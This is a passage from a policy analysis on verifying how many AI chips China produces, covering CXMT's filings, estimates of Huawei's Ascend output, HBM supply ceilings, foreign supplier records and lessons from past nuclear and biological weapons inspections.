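As a listed company, CXMT has to give investors information that it might prefer to keep private. Its directors guarantee that the information is true, accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for it. CXMT's *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的第二轮问询函的回复* (2025), its reply to the Shanghai exchange's second round of questions, opens with 22 pages on control and shareholdings, and also covers customers and companies related to CXMT. A verifier would want to ask about much the same subjects.

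However, CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the draft prospectus filed with its application, doesn't describe any of the projects it planned to fund as an HBM project. The three projects are upgrading its production lines, upgrading its DRAM technology, and research into future DRAM. The glossary also omits HBM, though it defines GDDR, a graphics memory that CXMT doesn't list among its products. The company probably knew about its HBM program when it wrote the draft, since Reuters' sources say that it began developing HBM3E as early as 2024.

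This doesn't prove that CXMT filed a false record. The list covers how CXMT would spend the proceeds of the share sale, not everything it makes, and it can afford an HBM program without that money. It is reportedly building an HBM packaging plant for at least 17.1 billion yuan, which is less than one month's profit at its third-quarter rate. HBM is also a form of DRAM, so the research project could include it without naming it. The press reports of early production appeared after the July listing and rely on anonymous sources, who could be wrong. Chinese disclosure rules also allow companies to withhold some state and business secrets, so even a deliberate omission might be legal.

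Investors and verifiers also care about different quantities. If CXMT left 400,000 stacks out of its declaration to a verifier and sold them for $500 each (an invented price), the sales would bring in $200 million, or half a percent of its $40 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Auditors often treat errors below about 5 percent of a company's pretax profit as too small to matter to investors. Even 5 percent of CXMT's net profit for those months would be $980 million, almost five times the revenue from the undeclared stacks.

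CXMT might not need to falsify its accounts, because it could truthfully include the $200 million in its total DRAM revenue, and that total would not reveal the number of HBM stacks. In CXMT's *财务报表及审计报告* (2026), Deloitte's Chinese firm gives the 2023 to 2025 accounts a clean opinion, but an auditor could give the same opinion whether or not the company had told a verifier about all its stacks. A stock market listing therefore offers less protection against hidden production than it seems to, unless the company also has to publish unit sales for each product.

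### How much independence remains

| Component of independence | Condition in the Chinese chain |
|---|---|
| Freedom from orders by the inspected state | Missing at every stage |
| Direct reporting to a foreign verifier | Missing unless Beijing permits it |
| Outside penalties for a false record | Weak, since investor rules don't cover chip counts |
| Separate owners | Weak, with public investors at every stage |
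| Competing interests | Weak against the state, stronger against a company acting alone |
| Ignorance of the figures others will report | Unknown, and lost if the state allocates wafers |
| A separate company making Huawei's HBM | Unknown |

How much the remaining independence helps depends on who is hiding the chips. If SMIC, a memory maker and a packager decided separately, each with the invented refusal probability of 0.3 used earlier, they would expose a scheme 66 percent of the time. That might be a fair model of Huawei hiding chips against Beijing's wishes, although Huawei's ties to its suppliers would lower the figure. If Beijing wanted the chips hidden, and the verifier thought it 90 percent likely that the government could force all three companies to join, the chance of exposure would fall to about 7 percent.

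The verifier could improve its estimate by learning who makes Huawei's HBM. If the maker is CXMT, the company at least has published accounts, several shareholders and customers other than Huawei. If it is a plant that Huawei funds and directs, the memory record would come from the same party as the chip design. Beijing could settle this by naming the company, which would reveal much less than releasing production figures. A verifier could reasonably ask for the name before agreeing to rely on any Chinese memory count.

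## What can outsiders still learn about a domestic chain?

Beijing can give orders to every Chinese company in the chain, but not to the foreign companies that supply them. Chinese fabs print circuits with Dutch and Japanese machines, and until 2026 most of the memory in Huawei's AI processors came from South Korea. The Chinese government can't alter these suppliers' sales records, and a verifier can read them without entering China.

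### What foreign suppliers can count

To print one layer of a circuit, a fab coats a wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and exposes it in a lithography scanner. Other tools etch the pattern and add new material, and the fab repeats the cycle dozens of times. The packager later mounts the dies on a substrate, a small circuit board with thin insulating films between its layers. China still buys at least some of each of these tools and materials abroad.

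| Input | Main foreign suppliers | What the supplier can count | What the count limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography scanners | ASML, Nikon | Machines sold | Wafers of every kind |
| Etching, deposition and bonding tools | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Besi | Machines sold | Capacity at one step |
| Spare parts and servicing | The toolmakers | Parts replaced, wafers run since the last visit | Wafers actually processed |
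| Photoresist | Japanese chemical companies | Liters, by grade | Layers printed |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Wafers, by size | Wafers started |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto | Area sold | Substrates for all large chips |
| HBM | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | Stacks | AI packages |

A scanner's sale shows that the machine exists but not how much the fab uses it. Servicing records are better, because an engineer who repairs a scanner can read how many wafers it has exposed. But since October 2022, US rules have barred American engineers from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a license, so toolmakers have lost some of their access to the plants a verifier cares about most. Photoresist sales also follow production fairly closely, because the liquid spoils within months, much sooner than tools or memory, and a fab can't store several years' supply.

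Little of this information is public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies directly to each other, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. That suggests a lot of new bonding capacity, but the figure covers all of Besi's Chinese customers and everything they make. EV Group, which makes bonding machines that Huawei will need for its planned stacked logic dies, is private and publishes no accounts. Most bonding tools also fall outside export controls, so governments have no license records for them.

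The buyer named in a supplier's records may not be the user. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe a growing group of shell companies around Huawei and the possible diversion of more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking tools. They also believe that TSMC still makes network switches and data center processors for Huawei under other names. If they are right, TSMC has a count of parts that go into Huawei's AI servers but doesn't know that they go there.

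### Ceilings on output

In the running example, a package needs 2 dies and 8 memory stacks. If D dies and H stacks are available, the number of packages can't exceed the smaller of D/2 and H/8. With 2,600,000 dies and 8,000,000 stacks, the limit is 1,000,000 packages, because the memory runs out first. Actual output may be much lower if parts are stored, spoiled or used elsewhere.

A ceiling on production is useful to a verifier when it is close to the declared figure. If a state declares 950,000 packages and can't have made more than 1,000,000, it is hiding at most 50,000. If the ceiling is 10,000,000, the verifier has learned almost nothing, because the state could be hiding as many as 9,050,000.

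Tool records put an upper limit on AI chip output, but the limit is too high to be useful. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. About 80 dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910 series fit on a wafer. If half of them work (an assumed yield), a year at that rate would produce 21.6 million good dies, enough for 10.8 million of the two-die Ascend 910C. Huawei shipped roughly 800,000 AI processors of all types in 2025. Much of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to phone processors, whose dies can be a sixth of the size, and only SMIC and its customers know how many wafers go to each product.

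The supply of HBM sets a much tighter ceiling. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies acquired 13 million foreign stacks, most of them before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. Like the chip in the running example, the 910C has 2 dies and 8 stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. The older 910B has half as much memory, so the same stacks would be enough for 3.2 million 910Bs.

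Even with an exact sales figure, outsiders have to guess much of what happens to the parts once they are in China. Epoch AI estimated how much of the stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumed that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, had gone to Huawei, and that Huawei lost a fifth of its packages in assembly. On those assumptions, Huawei's production to the end of 2025 had used 7.6 million stacks, and the remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs after losses. That estimate would rise to 540,000 if Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, or to 410,000 if it had lost only a tenth of its packages. Either increase is more than twice the 50,000-package diversion in the running example.

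### Estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend processors it makes, so outsiders have tried to estimate it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China. Each had a reason to favor its figure, since a low number suggests that the controls are working and Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China.

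Other estimates came from bank analysts and people who knew Huawei's plans. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives JP Morgan's forecast of the number of dies, and The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* repeats Bloomberg's report of Huawei's targets. McGuire, a former official who helped design the controls, published *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. He used the high end of the published figures as his middle case and doubled it for his high case.

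US officials expected "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expected Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI processors that year, more than half of them from Huawei. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* reports Huawei's planned shipments, citing the Wall Street Journal.

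| Source of estimate | Date | 2025 | 2026 | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Up to 200,000 | – | Chips | Unpublished |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 from Chinese HBM | Packages | Supply of dies and memory |
| Huawei targets, via Bloomberg | Sept. 2025 | About 300,000 | 600,000 | 910C packages | Unnamed sources |
| Same report | Sept. 2025 | Up to 1 million | 1.6 million | Dies | Unnamed sources |
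| JP Morgan | 2025 | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 | Large dies from Chinese fabs | Analysts' forecast |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | – | Chips sold | Other people's estimates |
| McGuire | Dec. 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Chips | Published estimates and assumed growth |
| US officials, via Bloomberg | Dec. 2025 | – | "A few million" | 910Cs | Unpublished |
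| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | – | Over 1.06 million | Processors shipped | Market forecast |
| Huawei plans, via Wall Street Journal | 2026 | About 750,000 | 1.5 million | Chips shipped | Unnamed sources |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Packages | For 2026, supply from each memory source |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of five, partly because they count different things. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so JP Morgan's 600,000 to 650,000 dies would make only 300,000 to 325,000 chips. The US figure may leave out imported dies, since an August 2025 letter from Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described it as the number that Huawei could manufacture "indigenously."

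The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments in China at about 812,000 cards, which normally hold one processor each, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. One of the earlier forecasts, 805,000 by Patel and colleagues, was less than 1 percent lower.

Huawei's revenue also suggests that it sold far more than 200,000 AI processors. Tom's Hardware puts the company's 2025 revenue from them at $7.5 billion. For 200,000 processors, that would be $37,500 each, nearly three times the price of a 910C board at the start of 2026 (90,000 yuan, or about $13,000). For IDC's figure of 812,000 cards, it would be about $9,200 each, which is plausible for a mix of 910Cs and cheaper 910Bs.

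But the shipment count doesn't show how many dies SMIC made. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei's processors contained about 1.46 million dies in 2025 and at most 760,000 in 2024. That is at most about 2.2 million in total, fewer than the 2.9 million they think Huawei obtained from TSMC. The TSMC dies would have been enough even if Huawei had spoiled a fifth of them in packaging. The US estimate of domestic production could therefore be right even though Huawei shipped four times that many processors.

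The agreement around 800,000 is also weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests. Epoch AI says it bases its Huawei volumes directly on other analysts' estimates, and Nvidia's report contained no modeling of its own. IDC and SemiAnalysis may have talked to some of the same suppliers and customers.

The US officials' estimate of "a few million" for 2026 was too high, unless they knew of a large supply of HBM that nobody else has found. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks, more than the entire foreign stockpile, and Huawei had already used much of that.

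The ceiling has also failed in the other direction. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM and concluded that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million processors in 2026 without more of it. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million:

| Memory | Processor | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Old foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
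| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The two analyses nearly agree about Chinese HBM, though Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. Most of the difference between them comes from the 950PR. Huawei calls this chip's memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to ordinary low-power memory, because it carries data at half the speed of the 910C's memory and, in a purported photograph, sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. This would explain how Huawei could plan 750,000 of these processors when no Chinese company made HBM in volume. It would also mean that half of Huawei's output no longer passes through the HBM stage, so a verifier who counted only HBM would miss it.

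A treaty would need much more precise estimates than any of these. Epoch AI rates the 1.5 million processors as equal to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. If Baker's threshold for a serious violation, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, refers to H100-class chips, it equals 1 to 11 percent of Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 turned out to be that accurate, but in September 2025 nobody could have known to trust it over the others.

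Epoch AI also does something close to reconciliation for the world's main chip designers. It converts their chip sales into the logic wafers, packaging capacity and HBM needed to make those chips, then compares the results with estimated supply. It cautions that it has to estimate yields and dies per wafer from public specifications and analysts' reports, because companies don't disclose them.

The Chinese chip designer Cambricon already publishes some of the data a verifier would want. Its 2025 annual report gives the number of units it produced and sold, but only as totals across all its products. Beijing evidently doesn't treat every chip count as secret, so a verifier could reasonably ask Huawei for at least the same figures.

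### HBM from the grey market

Since the December 2024 controls, Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on unofficial sellers of HBM, who typically charge several times the price outside China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The memory makers' records still include these stacks, but under another customer's name.

The records can balance even when the memory is on its way to China. Patel and colleagues say that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. A packager that made these chips could truthfully report how many stacks it received and how many it mounted. The diversion would happen later, when somebody in China removed the memory. To detect the diversion, a verifier would have to test the chips or ask why anyone was buying them.

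Epoch AI tried to measure this trade from the two distributors' monthly revenue filings. It attributed revenue above the usual level to smuggled HBM and, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, estimated that this was enough HBM for the 80,000 processors in the table above. It calls the estimate highly speculative. At three times that price, the same revenue would pay for only 27,000 processors' worth. Smugglers can also switch to other distributors once they know analysts are watching these two. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that this channel had closed after they exposed it, though others might have remained open.

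Accurate totals from all three memory makers wouldn't settle the question either. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of stacks are lost in assembly, so 80,000 processors with four stacks each would require 400,000 stacks. Nvidia's 2026 chips probably contain about 47 million, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half the world's supply. The smuggled stacks would be less than half a percent of world supply, well within ordinary packaging losses. To trace them, a verifier would need the makers' customer lists and preferably serial numbers.

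### As China replaces its suppliers

China is replacing foreign supplies fastest in memory. Nearly all of Huawei's processors used foreign HBM in 2025. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, Chinese companies supply the memory for about two thirds of Huawei's processors in 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

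This quickly weakens the ceiling. For example, suppose foreign suppliers report their share of the memory exactly, but outsiders can estimate the Chinese share only to within 30 percent (an invented figure).

| Foreign share of memory | Uncertainty in an output of 1,000,000 packages |
|---|---|
| 90% | ±30,000 |
| 50% | ±150,000 |
| 33% | ±200,000 |
| 0% | ±300,000 |

The uncertainty falls below 50,000 packages only when the foreign share is above 83 percent. Huawei was probably above that level in 2025 and is now far below it.

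The same thing happens with materials. As long as foreign companies supply all of a fab's photoresist, outsiders can use those sales to estimate the maximum number of layers it can print. Once a Chinese company also supplies an unknown amount, foreign sales no longer give an upper limit. Chinese companies already make blank wafers and older grades of photoresist, so foreign sales records for those materials are losing value first.

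Lithography will take longer. Epoch AI expects no Chinese version of the most advanced lithography scanners until after 2030, and analysts cited by World Journal think China will need at least ten years to catch up with today's technology. China is further along with other tools. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a machine for bonding dies in March 2026, and Huawei created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign designs. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools in 2024, spending $7.3 billion.

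Foreign toolmakers will still have lists of the machines they sold, but these lists will become less useful with time. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, so the date of a sale is a poor guide to when production began. Old scanners will also need parts, and foreign suppliers' sales of those parts will be the best remaining foreign record of how much the scanners are used. That record will be lost if a Chinese company learns to make the parts.

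### Do export controls help or hurt a verifier?

The debate over export controls is mostly about computing power. McGuire thinks the controls are working, because even under his high estimate, the computing power Huawei produces falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls have "already largely backfired," though he has an interest in selling to China. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* includes the view that controls help in the short term but do little in the long term, because China will seek self-sufficiency whatever the United States does.

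The controls affect a verifier differently depending on whether they apply to tools or to parts. Controls on tools probably help on balance. They give China a reason to build its own tools, but lithography is so difficult that this decade they mainly slow the growth of Chinese fabs and memory plants, which keeps foreign suppliers important for longer. The ban on American servicing is an exception because it removed people who could have seen how heavily the machines were used.

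Outsiders have lost more information through the ban on HBM. Before the ban, Samsung could count the stacks it sold to China, but analysts now have to infer the trade from distributors' revenue. The ban also gave Huawei a reason to design a processor that apparently needs no HBM, and gave CXMT a guaranteed market. But it greatly reduced the number of processors Huawei could make, so there are fewer to hide.

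Lifting the HBM ban just to recover the records would not be worth it, because Patel and colleagues estimated that unlimited HBM could raise Huawei's 2026 output from 300,000 910Cs to more than 5 million. It might be worthwhile under an agreement that already limited chip numbers. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing has asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, so it might let suppliers report every stack to the verifier in exchange for licensed memory. The verifier would still need a way to count Chinese-made HBM, and the offer will be worth less to Beijing each year as CXMT expands.

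## What happened when inspectors faced a state that controlled the whole chain?

No inspector has yet checked a national chip industry under a treaty. The closest evidence comes from five cases involving nuclear and biological weapons, in which a government could give orders to every plant and record keeper on its territory. Outsiders learned a lot in all five, but rarely by comparing the government's records with one another.

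### Growth medium in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created a Special Commission to make sure it did. Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons program. It declared only a small military research project, in which ten people at one site had written ten papers on three kinds of bacteria between 1986 and 1990.

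Growing bacteria in bulk takes large amounts of growth medium, the nutrient they feed on. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), an Iraqi state purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's figures, however, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening. Iraq said the agency had made a mistake.

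The Commission found 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war along with all the delivery papers. This resembles a packager's claim that it spoiled the missing parts, and the Commission tested it in a similar way. No hospital outside the riot areas had received any of the medium, and no one had sent new supplies to the hospitals that lost theirs, although plenty remained in storage. Iraq produced documents showing some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

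Much of the evidence came from abroad. The Commission asked the governments of Iraq's former suppliers for information about sales. In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it combined their answers with its inspectors' findings and tried to reconcile what Iraq had bought with what it could show. Suppliers also contradicted Iraq on other points. For example, Iraq denied trying to order particularly dangerous strains of anthrax, but the company it had approached confirmed the request.

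Iraq had also tried to mislead its suppliers. When it bought a fermenter for a plant called Al Hakam, it gave the seller a certificate naming a different site and organization. The seller therefore had an accurate record of the machine but the wrong destination, much as TSMC had an accurate count of the dies it made for Sophgo.

Iraq kept up its denial until July 1995, four years after the inspections began and seven after the purchase, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections. In March 1995 at least two Security Council members were pressing to lift trade sanctions on Iraq, but the evidence about the growth medium persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major program.

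The missing medium showed that Iraq probably had a weapons program, but not how large it was. According to a US intelligence estimate in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, Iraq admitted making 30,000 liters of concentrated biological agents. The Commission thought that Iraq could have made two to four times the anthrax spores and botulinum toxin it claimed. In 1999 the Commission told the United Nations that it still couldn't draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of it.

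Some of what the Commission knew came from a human source. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. According to a United Nations report later that year, much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations, and the Commission had to revise some of its own assessments.

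The Commission did much better with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 Scud-B missiles from one supplier, and by April 1995 the Commission had accounted for all of them as destroyed or used. It also investigated numerous reports of Scuds from other countries and found no evidence to support them. Missiles are easier to count than powder, and Iraq hadn't managed to build complete ones itself, so the supplier's total covered them all. A supplier's total would cover all of an inspected country's HBM stacks only while that country can't make its own.

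### Iran's uranium from China

In 1991 Iran imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds without reporting them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) does not name the seller. A source told the Los Angeles Times that the seller was China (*Iran Failed in Nuclear Reporting*).

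The seller therefore knew about the shipment from the start, but confirmed the sale only after the IAEA had asked repeatedly. In February 2003, nearly twelve years after importing the uranium, Iran admitted receiving it. An accurate record existed in another country, and a single comparison would have exposed the omission, so Iran's control of its own records had little to do with the delay.

This was partly because the rules did not require the comparison. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) only in 1992, so in 1991 it had no duty under the treaty to help inspectors with its exports. Iran argued that it had no duty to report either, because the shipment was smaller than one "effective kilogram," a unit that weights nuclear material by how useful it is for weapons. For natural uranium, one effective kilogram equals ten tonnes. The IAEA replied that the limit applied only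 to advance notice of imports, and that Iran had to report every such import afterward.

A chip agreement could easily repeat this mistake. If memory makers had to report only orders above a certain size, a buyer could stay below the limit or claim to have misunderstood it. Requiring the supplier to report every shipment, even if the buyer also reports it, would be safer.

Once inspectors reached the uranium, they weighed it and found a second problem. Of the total, 1,000 kilograms was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and Iran said it had never processed any of it. One small cylinder was lighter than Iran had declared, and Iran said 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves. Iran later admitted using some of the imported gas in centrifuge tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

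The missing gas was only 0.19 percent of the hexafluoride. A verifier comparing yearly totals would have attributed that to ordinary losses. The inspectors noticed it because they weighed containers one at a time, which is a good argument for checking individual parts and serial numbers as well as totals.

The sale record exposed the uranium import, but Iran had hidden more than that. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group drew attention to two large nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, and the IAEA's director visited them the following February.

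### What North Korea's plutonium showed

North Korea sent the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material on May 4, 1992. It reported separating about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. That is too little for a bomb. Albright (1994) recounts in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that North Korea then provided few operating records to support its account, and that no foreign supplier had a count of the plutonium.

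North Korea let inspectors take samples, which laboratories in the United States, Austria and elsewhere in Europe analyzed. One test measured how long ago the plutonium had been purified. Reactor plutonium contains plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 starts at zero and rises with time. For a half-life of about 14.3 years, the ratio after t years is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, which is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three.

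Inspectors had taken wipe samples from inside glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium. The americium in these samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one.

Another test checked whether the plutonium and the waste contained the same mixture of plutonium isotopes (forms of the element with different atomic weights), as they should if both came from the same fuel rods. The mixtures differed, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel as well. The IAEA also calculated from the mixture that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, so it should have contained more plutonium.

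North Korea answered that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how conditions varied inside the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the ones from the glove boxes.

Inspectors began finding discrepancies in North Korea's declaration within months, sooner than in any of the other cases. North Korea controlled all the paperwork, but to make the samples agree with it, officials would have had to predict what foreign laboratories could measure and then prepare matching plutonium and waste. Reducing every plant's figures by 5 percent doesn't work on an isotope ratio, because the ratio is the same for any quantity.

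For the same reason, the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. A wipe from a glove box looks the same whether the plant purified 100 grams or 10 kilograms. The inspectors considered one explanation that implied a few tens of extra grams and another that implied several kilograms. Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms in total, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates may be high because nobody wants to be caught guessing too low.

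To settle the amount, the IAEA needed access to the rest of the waste. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites that had been covered with earth. Inspectors had already walked through a building at one of them without realizing it might have a basement. When they asked to go back and take samples, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the NPT. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors couldn't select the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct its history.

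So North Korea could not easily falsify the physical evidence, but it could stop inspectors from collecting more. The IAEA could demand a special inspection but could not enforce one. It has also been very reluctant to demand them. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, finds only two minor exceptions in about fifty years, in Romania and North Korea.

### Fifteen years of South African files

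South Africa enriched its own uranium in its own plants, and the state controlled every stage from enrichment to finished bombs, so it is the closest of the five cases to a fully domestic chip chain. But it wanted inspectors to believe its declaration, so it is a poor test of how well they would cope with a government that lied about its production.

South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 and sent its inventory of nuclear material to the IAEA in October. Inspectors then had to judge whether the inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that they visited every location they asked to see and obtained accounts and operating records from the mid-1970s onward, with figures for electricity use from 1980. The rules required South Africa to keep only five years of records. A speaker in a training transcript published by PNNL, an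 American national laboratory, says that inspectors could assess completeness only because the country had, luckily, kept fifteen years of records.

The inspectors' main calculation resembled the comparison of dies and packages. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small product with more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and a large remainder with less. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out. For example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant uses it to make 5 kilograms of product that is 90 percent uranium-235, the product contains 4.5 kilograms of the isotope, and the remainder should contain the other 2.6, at a concentration of about 0.26 percent.

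The result depends heavily on how accurately the plant measured its waste. In the example, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the concentration of uranium-235 in the waste would make 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235 seem to disappear, equivalent to about 4 percent of the product. South Africa's plant managers had measured the product carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of the waste, which they considered nearly worthless. As might be expected, the inspectors found an apparent discrepancy at each of the two enrichment plants.

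The inspectors needed another year and four more visits to reduce the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb material. They examined thousands of records of its operation and shutdowns, along with reports on chemical losses peculiar to its design. They concluded in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. They hadn't yet resolved the discrepancy at the other plant, which made fuel for power stations.

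Comparing the records thus produced a false alarm and no evidence of cheating. If the government had been hostile, the inspectors might never have known whether the alarm was false. A chip packager that kept poor scrap records could cause the same confusion.

In 1992 the inspectors also missed two shafts from the 1970s for testing a bomb at Vastrap, an air force site in the Kalahari Desert. Acting on information they had received, they visited the site, where their hosts said that a corrugated metal building was for storage and repairs. The IAEA reported the shafts after South Africa's president announced in March 1993 that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before the agreement took effect.

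South Africa had made six complete nuclear weapons and the uranium core of a seventh. It had melted down the bomb-grade uranium and included it in its declared inventory, so inspectors were right in 1992 to find no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. South Africa had left out only what the uranium had been for. Records can give accurate quantities even when everyone involved hides the material's purpose, and accurate quantities might be enough for an agreement that limits the number of chips.

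The confession let inspectors compare records from two stages. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation had made the uranium, and the state arms company, Armscor, had made the weapons. From their transfer records, the inspectors concluded that Armscor had returned all the bomb-grade uranium. The same government owned both organizations, so matching records would prove little by themselves. Inspectors had better reason to trust them because they had also measured the uranium, and because the government had already given up the weapons and gained nothing by keeping a little material back.

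South Africa refused to identify its foreign uranium suppliers and withheld the shipping documents, so inspectors could not check those imports against an outside record. It had also destroyed most of the classified weapons documents before its announcement. Kelley, who worked on the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, gives as his first lesson that evidence should not be destroyed before someone has analyzed it thoroughly.

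### Scientists who left the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in the early 1970s that also made medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The security service confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept tissue samples and notes. They later showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which eating infected meat could not explain. Their evidence reached scientists abroad only in the early 1990s, after the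 Soviet Union collapsed.

Abramova and Grinberg kept truthful records even though the state wanted false ones. They refused, at some personal risk, to help with the concealment, but for more than a decade they had no safe way to tell anyone outside the country.

The main breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. American and British officials visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was offensive. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States the same year and gave a much fuller account.

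The Soviet case is weak evidence about record checks because nobody carried any out. The convention had no inspectors and required no production accounts. If inspectors had compared purchases of growth medium with vaccine output, they might have found what the Special Commission found in Iraq. But the Soviet Union could make its own medium, so inspectors would probably have had only Soviet figures to compare.

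The case is stronger evidence about how long many people can keep a secret. If just 1,000 of the staff had understood the program's purpose, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year (one of the invented risks used earlier), the chance of the secret surviving for fifteen years would have been less than one in a million. An even chance would have required a yearly risk of about 0.005 percent per person, twenty times lower. Soviet employees could rarely travel, knew little about other institutes and faced severe punishment for talking. Chip engineers in China today travel more and change jobs more easily, but a verifier shouldn't assume that a large workforce makes exposure likely.

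### What decided the outcome

| Case | Government's account | What tested it | Who held that evidence | From hidden activity to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Small research project only | Imports of growth medium | Foreign suppliers and their governments | 7 years |
| Iran | No mention of the 1991 uranium | Confirmation of the sale | The supplier state | Nearly 12 years |
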